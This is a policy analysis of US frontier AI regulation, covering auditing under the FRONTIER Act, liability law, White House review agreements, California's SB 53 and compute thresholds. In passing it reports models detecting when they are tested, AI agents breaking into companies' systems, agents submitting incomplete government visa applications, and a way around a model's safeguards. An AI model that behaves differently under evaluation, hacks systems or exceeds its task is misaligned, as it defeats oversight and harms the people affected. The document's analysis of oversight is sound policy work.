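Third-party auditing has support from people who disagree about much else. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already backed it. That support may partly depend on keeping the term vague, because "auditing" could mean checking that a company followed its own framework or judging whether the framework is adequate, and the first is far less threatening.

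#### The verifier's customer

Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would choose the organisation that judges them, and the Under Secretary would set most of the rules on how that organisation is funded. The bill bars fees that depend on the result of a compliance audit, but it has no equally specific ban for verification organisations. Even a fixed fee gives a verifier a reason to keep its client happy, especially in a market with perhaps five clients.

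Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes" will keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. Competition should help verifiers develop better tests, but it may also reward the most lenient verifier if developers choose who verifies them.

The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out not to have adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but the incentive could be weak because disasters that expose lenient reports are rare. As an invented example, if a verifier earns $20 million a year from one developer and a harsh report carries a 50% chance of losing the contract, the expected cost of that report is $10 million. If the verifier's licence is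 worth $100 million and a lenient report has a 1% chance of being exposed by a disaster, the expected cost of the lenient report is only $1 million.

Repeat checks could change that. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. If such a check had a 20% chance of exposing a lenient report and ending the verifier's licence, the expected cost of leniency would rise to $20 million, and the verifier would be better off financially reporting honestly.

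Lawsuits would put little extra pressure on licensed verifiers, because the bill makes them immune from claims over catastrophes. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small organisation might be unable to buy insurance against a disaster that killed thousands, and perhaps no competent organisation would apply for a licence. But the immunity makes the repeat checks more important.

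A more direct solution would be for the government to assign verifiers. Developers would pay into a common fund, and the Under Secretary would choose each company's verifier and rotate the assignments. Verifiers could still compete to develop better tests, but for the government's approval. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to pay for their registration, so adding this levy would be a modest change. Assigning verifiers would not stop them from going easy on a company that might later hire their staff, which would need a separate rule. It would also give more influence to the Under Secretary, who could favour verifiers that shared the administration's views.

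#### The shortage of competent verifiers

Developers would not have to hire a verifier until at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client, so the duty would never begin if no applicant qualified. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days and the first licence followed immediately, developers would have until about 18 months after the bill became law to hire a verifier, and the first report could arrive six months after that.

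The bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry, but the people best able to judge a frontier lab's safeguards have often worked at one. Applying the requirement strictly could leave too few experts, while relaxing it could let people judge their former colleagues. The sponsors seem to have foreseen this problem. They would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. Verifiers could also hire specialists for part of an assessment while remaining responsible for all of it.

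A government laboratory could do the work instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a policy blueprint from OpenAI, argues that with only about five frontier labs, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. Developers would also no longer choose their own examiners. But the institute warns that the strength of a testing requirement depends on CAISI's capacity, and CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. An understaffed office might delay models needlessly or approve them without examining them properly.

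Verifiers also depend on insiders to tell them what official records leave out. The discussion draft had whistleblower protections, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced has none. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an otherwise admiring analysis on LessWrong, notes the omission. Anthropic's draft includes whistleblower protections.

#### The limits of testing

Even a competent and honest verifier would find it hard to rule out rare failures through ordinary testing. Suppose it runs an agent through 3,000 varied tests and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. At that rate, agents that carry out ten million tasks a day could still fail ten times a day, though most failures would do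 little harm.

Real tests are less reassuring than the calculation suggests, because a new model may meet situations that nobody thought to test. Nat Purser directs US policy at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers. She told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Verification could therefore become less reliable as models become more dangerous.

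A verifier can be much more certain about some specific weaknesses than about an overall verdict of "safe". It can show that an outsider could steal a model's weights, that a known jailbreak still works, that a test environment has a route to the internet or that no one at the company is watching its agents. The company can fix these weaknesses, and the verifier can find them without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act requires the verifier to report them but leaves the developer free to ignore many of them. A law could instead require the developer to fix a demonstrated weakness within a set time or justify the delay to the Under Secretary.

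## Whether liability law and agreements with the White House are enough

People injured by an AI system can already sue the company behind it, and the president can already press companies to accept safety measures. If both pressures are strong enough, Congress and the states don't need to pass new laws. Jay Clayton, who heads the White House's AI task force, comes close to this view. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he argues existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can address harms from AI.

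### How the threat of a lawsuit works

Most American injury law is common law, which judges develop case by case. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In a product-liability case, the injured person can instead show that the product had a defect, such as a needlessly dangerous design or a missing warning.

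Courts often decide whether care was reasonable by using a comparison that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company should take a precaution if the precaution costs less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose a $1 million filter would remove a 10% chance of a $50 million accident. The expected harm is $5 million, so a court would probably call it negligent to skip the filter. A company that expects to pay for the accident will buy the filter without being told to. No official has to know that the filter exists, which is an advantage when companies understand their models better than legislatures do.

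Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, defends this approach in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. He points out that AI lacks the protection most internet services get from Section 230, a federal statute that shields them from many lawsuits over what their users post. Common law already applies to AI, so Ball thinks companies can be held liable without a new law. He expects the present rules to work well for the next few years and perhaps much longer.

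Early cases give him some support. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue negligence and product-liability claims against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before his suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. The case also involved one victim and a record of his conversations with one product, whereas the victims of a biological attack might not know which model the attacker had used.

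MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Clayton telling developers whose products hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." After the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, Hugging Face could probably claim the cost of repairing its systems if it proved negligence. Its customers would find it harder to recover lost business, because courts usually don't award damages for purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness. Australia had little damage to claim for after the Medicare breach. Damages depend on the harm done, so a developer pays almost nothing in court for a near miss, even if it reveals a serious danger.

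### A company with too little to lose

The deterrent also weakens when a disaster would cost more than the company is worth. In a hypothetical case, a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a $0.5 billion precaution would remove the risk. The precaution costs less than the expected harm of $1 billion. But a company with only $20 billion to lose has an expected loss of $0.2 billion, so it has a financial reason to skip the precaution.

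| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $100 billion | $20 billion |
| Expected loss, at a 1% chance | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Cost of the precaution | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Net gain from taking the precaution | $0.5 billion | −$0.3 billion |

A court using Hand's comparison would find the company negligent, but the company would still save money by skipping the precaution, because the disaster would bankrupt it and leave $80 billion of harm uncompensated. The threat of a lawsuit would make the precaution worthwhile only if the company had at least $50 billion to lose.

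Google and Meta are worth far more than $50 billion, so liability could work on them in this case. But it would fail for a large enough disaster. If a pathogen killed five million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $50 trillion, which no company could pay.

Difficulty proving a case and delays in payment weaken the incentive further. Suppose the victims have a 50% chance of winning, and the company would pay eight years after the disaster. If the company discounts future costs by 10% a year, a dollar paid then counts as about 47 cents today. Its expected cost in the example falls from $200 million to about $47 million, less than a tenth of the cost of the precaution. Interest added by the court would offset some of the effect of the delay.

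Even a 50% chance of liability may be too high an estimate for a biological attack. The victims would have to show that the attacker used the company's model, that its answers made a difference and that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped the attacker, while the company holds most of the records. The company could also argue that the attacker's crime, rather than its own carelessness, was the legal cause of the deaths.

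Some new legislation could therefore make lawsuits more effective. Published test results and incident reports would give claimants evidence, and in many states breaking a safety statute counts as evidence of negligence or establishes it. Ball himself wants a federal law requiring frontier developers to disclose how they test for and reduce severe risks. He thinks the evidence that models can help with cyberattacks and biology justifies modest action, but that detailed government rules on safeguards would probably do more harm than good.

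The disclosure duty Ball proposes would depend on a developer's research spending, so it would cover Safe Superintelligence, a lab that plans to release no public product until it has built superintelligence. In return, Ball would bar several kinds of state AI law for three years. He favors common law over new liability rules and detailed safety rules, but he does not argue that Congress should do nothing.

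### Insurance, strict liability and punitive damages

One way to strengthen liability law is strict liability, under which a developer would pay for the harm its model caused even if it had taken reasonable care. Victims would no longer have to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, which could help a great deal when only insiders understand the safeguards. But they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and a company with $20 billion still could not pay $100 billion in damages.

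Insurance could cover the missing $80 billion. If the company had to carry $100 billion of insurance at a fair price, the premium would be about $1 billion without the precaution and almost nothing with it, so spending $0.5 billion on the precaution would save the company money.

But a company has little reason to voluntarily insure more than the $20 billion it could lose, so only a legal requirement would produce the full effect. The insurer would also have to judge whether the precaution works, with no past AI catastrophes to learn from. And the market may not be able to provide $100 billion of cover. For nuclear power, a 1957 federal statute led to a system in which reactor owners buy private insurance and share the cost of a larger accident. The statute also limits their total liability, which leaves the worst losses to the victims or the government.

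Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed using punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensating the victim. A court could award them after a small accident that showed a company had risked a much larger one.

Suppose the careless company in the example also has a 10% chance of an accident that does $50 million of damage. The company would never pay for $0.8 billion of the expected harm from the catastrophe. Punitive damages of $8 billion for the smaller accident, which the company could afford, would make up for that, because a 10% chance of paying $8 billion is an expected cost of $0.8 billion.

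However, $8 billion is 160 times the damage from the small accident. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. At nine times, the award would be $450 million and the expected cost only $45 million. Many states also allow punitive damages only for conduct worse than ordinary negligence. With these limits, courts probably could not close the gap by themselves.

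Lawsuits are therefore best suited to harm that a victim can prove and a company can afford to compensate. For a catastrophe, something has to influence the company before the harm occurs, and agreements with the government might help.

### Testing by agreement

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and got access to their major new models before and after release. According to the National Law Review, CAISI's recent agreements cover unclassified tests for risks related to cyberattacks, critical infrastructure, and biological and chemical weapons. CAISI can tell a company that a safeguard is weak, but a voluntary agreement gives it no power to stop the company from releasing the model.

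In early May 2026 the White House was considering going much further by requiring government clearance before the release of some frontier models, according to reports described by the National Law Review. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews.

By 21 May the plan had shrunk to a voluntary review of up to 90 days, with no penalties. President Trump was due to sign it that day but dropped it a few hours before the signing. Lee (2026) writes in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, had relayed Silicon Valley's objections by phone.

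Trump signed a version of the order with a shorter review on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The two can then choose those partners together, so that a power company, for example, can fix its software before hackers get a similar tool.

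The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or any requirement for advance approval. The section also covers only cyber abilities. A model dangerously good at biology but poor at hacking would fall outside it, though CAISI could still test that model under an agreement.

### Is the review voluntary in practice?

Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models without using the order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received an export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The directive applied to all foreign nationals, including those who work for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The directive gave no specific details of the government's security concern.

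Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found what the government considered a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic called the methods simple and said other public models had similar weaknesses. The Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Secretary Howard Lutnick said his staff had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable.

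Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on the release of future models. OpenAI faced milder pressure. At the White House's request, it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, though it objected to making this the long-term practice. Altman said he did not like "the government picking the customers".

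Neither case proves that the government would punish a company for refusing a review. It acted against Anthropic because of a reported weakness in a model, and both cases came before officials finished the review procedure in August. But companies now know that Commerce can cut off a product within hours. Although the review is legally voluntary, a large developer that depends on foreign customers and staff would take a considerable risk by refusing it.

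Outsiders cannot easily judge how the review works because the government has kept the procedure secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the procedure was still unpublished on 10 September. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that it exempts open-source models and limits employees' use of a new model during the 30 days. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), large companies have read the document, but the government largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

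### The September accord

After several companies had disclosed break-ins by their agents, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a broader agreement on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks each company to do four things:

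- control and monitor its models during training and use, including to prevent unintended hacking;
- have an internal team check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the whole process.

This goes further than many company frameworks because it covers training and involves both outsiders and the board. But the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That makes the review closer to a compliance audit, which a weak control could pass.

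Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord sets no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Companies' documented record of keeping their earlier voluntary commitments to the White House was uneven.

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Clayton leads. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the defence department and the federal personnel office. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found no role for the group at the time in enforcing the accord. The task force has since taken on part of that role by agreeing dates with the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of a meeting on 3 December.

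| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for controls on models |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to have a board committee review compliance with the accord |

The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing. But the companies have no deadline for completing an audit and face no penalty for missing the dates (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and agree on a very narrow assessment months later.

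### Speed and secrecy without a statute

The White House can move much faster than a legislature. If the companies meet the December deadline, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois starts to require them. The June directive took effect on the day it arrived. The government can also change a deal quickly, without amending a law, for example by adding a new kind of test after an incident.

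Secrecy also has legitimate uses. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn which weaknesses interest the government. Companies may also reveal more about a dangerous model in a confidential meeting than in a public filing.

Congress could give an agency many of the advantages of a White House deal. A statute can set the purpose and limits of a review while allowing classified tests and quick emergency orders, as the FRONTIER Act partly does. A deal's main advantage is that it can start before legislators agree on the wording of a law. That matters when a new model may be weeks away, but it is a weaker reason to rely on deals for years.

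Agreements with the White House guarantee little. Trump dropped the May order after one round of objections, even though the review it called for was voluntary, and the next president could revoke the June order on the first day in office. A company that spends heavily on reviews today can't be sure that its rivals will have to do the same next year, so the agreements only partly relieve the competitive pressure that makes voluntary promises hard to keep.

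Existing law can make a company's promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against false safety claims, so it might bring a case against a company that falsely claimed to have followed the accord. A first case would usually lead to an order to stop rather than a fine. The government can also write safety terms into its contracts with AI companies, and courts can enforce those terms. But the terms bind only companies that want the government's business, and officials must be willing to enforce them.

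Limited court review is another weakness. The June order gives nobody a right to sue over how the government carries it out. The main export-control statute also exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary process for challenging federal agencies, so a company may have only constitutional or other narrow claims. Limited review helps the government act quickly in an emergency, but it also makes it easier for officials to favour one company or punish another for reasons unrelated to safety.

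Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release. It asked for a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" in its statement on the June directive, quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had just lost the use of two products, so it had an obvious interest in limiting the government's discretion. But such a process would also protect the public from an administration that approved a dangerous model as a favour.

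The accord leaves room for legislation. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes it as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Clayton's task force is also considering mandatory incident reporting. MeriTalk links this to a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

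Existing law may help victims of an incident recover their losses, but it does not generally require developers to report incidents that harm no one. The task force's recommendations are due by February 2027. If they include requiring every frontier developer to report incidents, with penalties for failing to do so, the administration will probably need Congress to pass that requirement.

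## Whether a statute would come too early or favour the largest companies

Someone who finds existing law and White House agreements inadequate may still oppose a new statute, because a bad law could be worse than none. Critics say a frontier AI law would lock in immature tests, cover the wrong models, protect the largest companies from competition and slow the United States relative to China. California has already debated many of these objections, over a bill its governor vetoed in 2024 and a narrower one he signed a year later.

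### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations in training. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that it would also have covered outside companies that spent at least $10 million modifying such a model. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

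Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill selected models by size. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how people would use a model, and he wanted rules based on evidence that federal and state bodies were still gathering. But he agreed with Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener replied that the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reports.

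*Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, by thezvi, argues against regulating uses because a rule about what people may do with an unsafe model is hard to enforce once they have it. That is true of terrorists, who will ignore the rule, but hospitals and employers are easier to inspect. Newsom's use-based approach therefore suits everyday harms better than the catastrophes SB 1047 addressed.

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, has the same flaw he found in SB 1047. Computing power and revenue still determine which companies it covers. The big change is that its duties are much lighter, so covering the wrong companies does less damage.

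Newsom's fear about small models has also not come true so far. The worst known break-ins of 2026 came from models made by OpenAI and Anthropic. SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face because of how it defines an incident, and a lower compute threshold would not have changed that. But smaller developers may have had failures that nobody has disclosed.

### Putting immature tests into law

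When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he commissioned a study of the evidence, published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report called the methods for testing models "nascent and ad hoc" and found no common standard for measuring how much AI adds to a person's abilities. It also warned that models can often detect when they are being tested, so tests may understate the danger.

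A statute that prescribed a particular test could require companies to keep using it even if it was a bad test. It could also fix how often they test. A legal limit of three months between tests would have blocked Anthropic's switch to six months in 2024, whether or not the company was right to make it.

This objection is much weaker against a duty to disclose. Writing in Hyperdimensional, even Dean Ball, who opposes detailed safety rules, accepts such a duty, partly because most frontier developers already write the necessary documents. Bommasani and colleagues favour measures that produce evidence, such as published information, access for outside researchers and incident reports. Legislators can use that evidence to decide whether to require more.

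Stricter duties need a way to keep up with the science. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would let officials update the minimum requirements for company frameworks without going back to Congress. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators can also make rules, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) says the state's technology department must make those recommendations every year. Rulemaking is usually faster than legislation, but an agency still has to consult the public, and a new administration can use the same power to weaken the rules.

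A law can also refer to current best practice. The FRONTIER Act would require a company to explain in its framework how it incorporates "widely-accepted" national, international and industry methods. That standard would rise as the methods improve. But if every lab tests badly, bad tests become the accepted practice, and a company could meet the requirement by explaining how it uses them, without making anyone safer.

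Expiry dates force legislators to revisit a law. Ball's proposed bill would end its ban on certain state laws on a set date but keep its disclosure duties. It could also make sense for Congress to let an experimental testing requirement expire unless renewed, but make incident reporting permanent, because a record of incidents becomes more useful as it grows. However, a deadlocked Congress could let a good rule lapse.

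### What waiting costs

Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to argue for acting while a technology is young. Researchers were warning about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student's program, meant only to count the machines on the internet, spread out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The weaknesses remained when the internet became a commercial network, and by then they were much harder to fix.

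The same history gives critics a reason for caution, because an early statute can also be hard to undo. Whether to wait depends on how likely legislators are to improve a law later. Suppose AI causes the same expected harm every year, a law passed today would prevent 20% of it, and a law passed after two more years of research would prevent 40%.

| Choice | Harm prevented over ten years, in years' worth of harm |
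|---|---|
| Pass the early law and never improve it | 2.0 |
| Wait two years and pass the better law | 3.2 |
| Pass the early law and replace it after two years | 3.6 |

An early law that blocks a better one is therefore worse than waiting. But the figure for waiting assumes that the legislature is certain to pass the better law on time. If the chance of that is below 62.5%, even an early law that is never improved prevents more harm than waiting. Congress has debated AI for years without passing a frontier law, so a promise to legislate later is hard to rely on. The example leaves out the costs of the laws, so it is most relevant to low-cost duties such as incident reporting.

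Supporters of early action also argue that legislators write worse rules after a disaster, when they are angry and in a hurry. The record is mixed. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and later narrowed some of its surveillance powers. But a poisonous medicine that killed more than 100 Americans in 1937 led to a 1938 law that still underlies American drug regulation. Congress had been considering versions of that law since 1933, so it already had drafts to work from. A frontier AI bill that fails now could give legislators a similar starting point. Preventing deaths is a stronger reason to act before a disaster than avoiding badly written rules after one.

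The evidence Newsom wanted began to appear soon after his veto. Bommasani and colleagues quote OpenAI's April 2025 warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

SB 53 took effect fifteen months after the veto, and no known AI catastrophe happened in between. That is weak evidence that waiting was safe, because even at a 5% annual risk of catastrophe, California would have had a 94% chance of avoiding one over that period.

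### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Compute thresholds rest on the idea that models trained with more operations are more capable. Better algorithms weaken that link. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies both ends of that range to a model that needs 10^26 operations today.

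| | Falls by a factor of 3 a year | Falls by a factor of 60 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Needed today | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Needed in one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Needed in two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Even at the slower rate, a developer could build an equally capable model next year with a third of the compute and stay well outside the scope of the American laws.

Training after the first run can also raise a model's abilities. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act count this later training towards the threshold, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that it could push a model over. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts typical fine-tuning at less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would still be below the threshold after typical fine-tuning,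 though a very large reinforcement-learning run could push it over.

A developer can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, a method called distillation. The small model gains some of the larger one's abilities with far less compute. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not expressly count the operations used to train the larger model.

Other gains come after training has finished. Suppose a model finds a way into a protected computer in 5% of its attempts. If an attacker runs it 50 times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 92%. Repeated attempts are more useful in hacking, where the attacker can easily see which one succeeded, than in biology, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory. A model can also spend longer reasoning about each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with hypothetical figures, in which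 a capability needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it does much more computing when it answers. None of the compute thresholds the paper reviews includes the computing a model does when it answers.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024), from the technology think tank ITIF, concluded that compute is a poor standard for judging risk. Compute is still a useful first filter, because the newest and most capable models still tend to need the most of it. A threshold is therefore likely to catch the first model to reach a new danger, when people know least about it. It is much worse at catching models that reach the same level with less compute a year or two later, which would be just as useful to a terrorist. Ansari and the California researchers both recommend using compute to decide which models need a closer look,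 and other measures to judge the risk.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. They would have to review the threshold at least every two years and consider improvements in both hardware and algorithms. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more small companies could then cross it with models that may be harmless. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make models below the threshold more dangerous. At the slower rate in the table, the compute needed to train an equally dangerous model would fall by a factor of nine in the two years allowed between reviews.

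The restriction does stop an agency from steadily expanding its own authority. Congress could keep most of that protection by allowing officials to lower the threshold only after tests show that models below it have reached a defined level of danger. The bill already delays any change by at least 180 days, which would give newly covered companies time to prepare. Its revenue and spending criteria would still exempt most of those companies from the heavier duties.

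### Who pays for compliance

A fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for a small company. Spending $1 million takes 10% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 million a year, but only 0.2% if it earns $500 million. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* argues that large firms with big legal departments can cope with regulation while startups cannot, and suggests that this may explain why Anthropic wants regulation.

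Estimates of the compliance burden of frontier laws are poor. Some concern the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed Commerce Department rule under an executive order that President Trump later revoked. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports the department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year across all the companies covered. Rinehart also asked three language models to act as compliance officers and make their own estimates. AEI's *Why New York’s new AI legislation is problematic* applies a similar method to the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed.

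| Rule | Estimated burden on one company | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Commerce reporting rule | 333 hours a year | Department's total, divided among 15 companies |
| 2024 Commerce reporting rule | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year | Three language models |
| 2024 Commerce reporting rule | $570,000 to $815,500 a year | Chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company |
| RAISE Act as first passed | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | Language models |

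Industry groups told the department that its figure was much too low. Official estimates of paperwork are unreliable, and a language model's guess is hardly better evidence. According to Rinehart, government auditors found one official estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Still, even the highest estimate of hours implies a small cost for the companies that would pay it. At $395 an hour, the highest contract rate Rinehart uses for any rule, 2,810 hours would cost about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. *SB 53 FAQs*, written by a supporter of the bill, cites an estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million in mid-2024, so the paperwork would have added less than 2% to the cost of one run.

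Few companies would face these costs. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* reports that the department expected its rule to cover between zero and 15 well-resourced companies. Representative Scott Franklin says in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill targets a "handful of companies" and leaves startups alone. That may change as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of a 10^26 run halved every two years, it would be about $17 million by mid-2028, and more startups would fall into the bill's lowest tier, though that tier requires no framework or audit.

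The startup objection was stronger against the first version of the RAISE Act. American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, an industry campaign, complained that the act added up training costs over a company's whole life, so every startup would eventually pass its $100 million threshold. Most startups never spend close to that much on training, but a lifetime total can only rise, so a slow-growing company could have ended up under rules meant for the largest labs. New York has since replaced this test with California's revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

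A stricter law would cost companies more than paperwork. If a company had to spend $20 million a year on tests, security and outside assessment, this would take 4% of revenue from a lab just above the $500 million threshold but 0.05% from one with $40 billion. The burden would therefore be heaviest for a mid-sized challenger, which is large enough for the full duties to apply but much smaller than the leaders. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by reserving its most expensive duty, a licensed outside assessment, for the largest developers.

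Anthropic and OpenAI may well gain from the laws they support. Anthropic already publishes a framework and regular risk reports, so a law requiring them would add less work for it than for a rival that publishes little. But the rivals put at a disadvantage would mostly be other large companies, because the thresholds exempt small ones. Both companies might also hope that a mild law will prevent a harsher one, which is a more plausible selfish motive than keeping out startups that the law does not cover.

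The suspicion that large companies support regulation to keep out competitors deserves more weight when one asks the government to require licences, as OpenAI once did. Waiting months for approval could ruin a new company with one product, while an established lab could live on its existing sales. Closer monitoring of training runs, which OpenAI proposed to California after its agents' break-ins, would protect established companies from newcomers much less.

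Opponents of regulation also have money at stake. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and other technology groups opposed the RAISE Act, and that one industry campaign had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in New York in 2025. A company's motives are a reason to read its proposals closely, but they don't show whether a particular legal duty is worth having.

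### Would a law help China catch up?

President Trump, quoted in Reason, wants one federal standard so that "nobody will ever be able to compete with America." Reason does not estimate how much state laws would slow American companies. It also favours a national framework, so its argument is mainly about differing state rules and gives little support to having no law at all.

A disclosure or audit duty could help China only if it noticeably delayed American companies. Even 2,810 hours is only about a year and a half of work for one person. SB 53 lets a developer publish its report at the same time as the model, and a yearly compliance audit does not require anyone to stop work. So the delay would have to come from something else, such as safety experts, who are scarce, spending weeks with auditors instead of finishing the tests a release depends on.

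A law that makes companies wait could shrink the American lead over China, and the effect depends on what it delays. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and produce two generations of models a year. If the law delays each release by a month but work on the next model continues on schedule, the lead in public products falls to five months and stays there. If it also delays the start of each new generation by a month, the labs lose two months a year and the lead is gone in three years. Concern about China is therefore a much stronger argument against a long licensing process than against an audit.

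The argument also depends on Chinese developers escaping the same burden. The FRONTIER Act could apply to a Chinese company that offers a large enough model in the United States. But a Chinese lab with more efficient methods might match its American rivals while staying below 10^26 operations, and then only the Americans would have to comply. A threshold that officials cannot lower makes this more likely.

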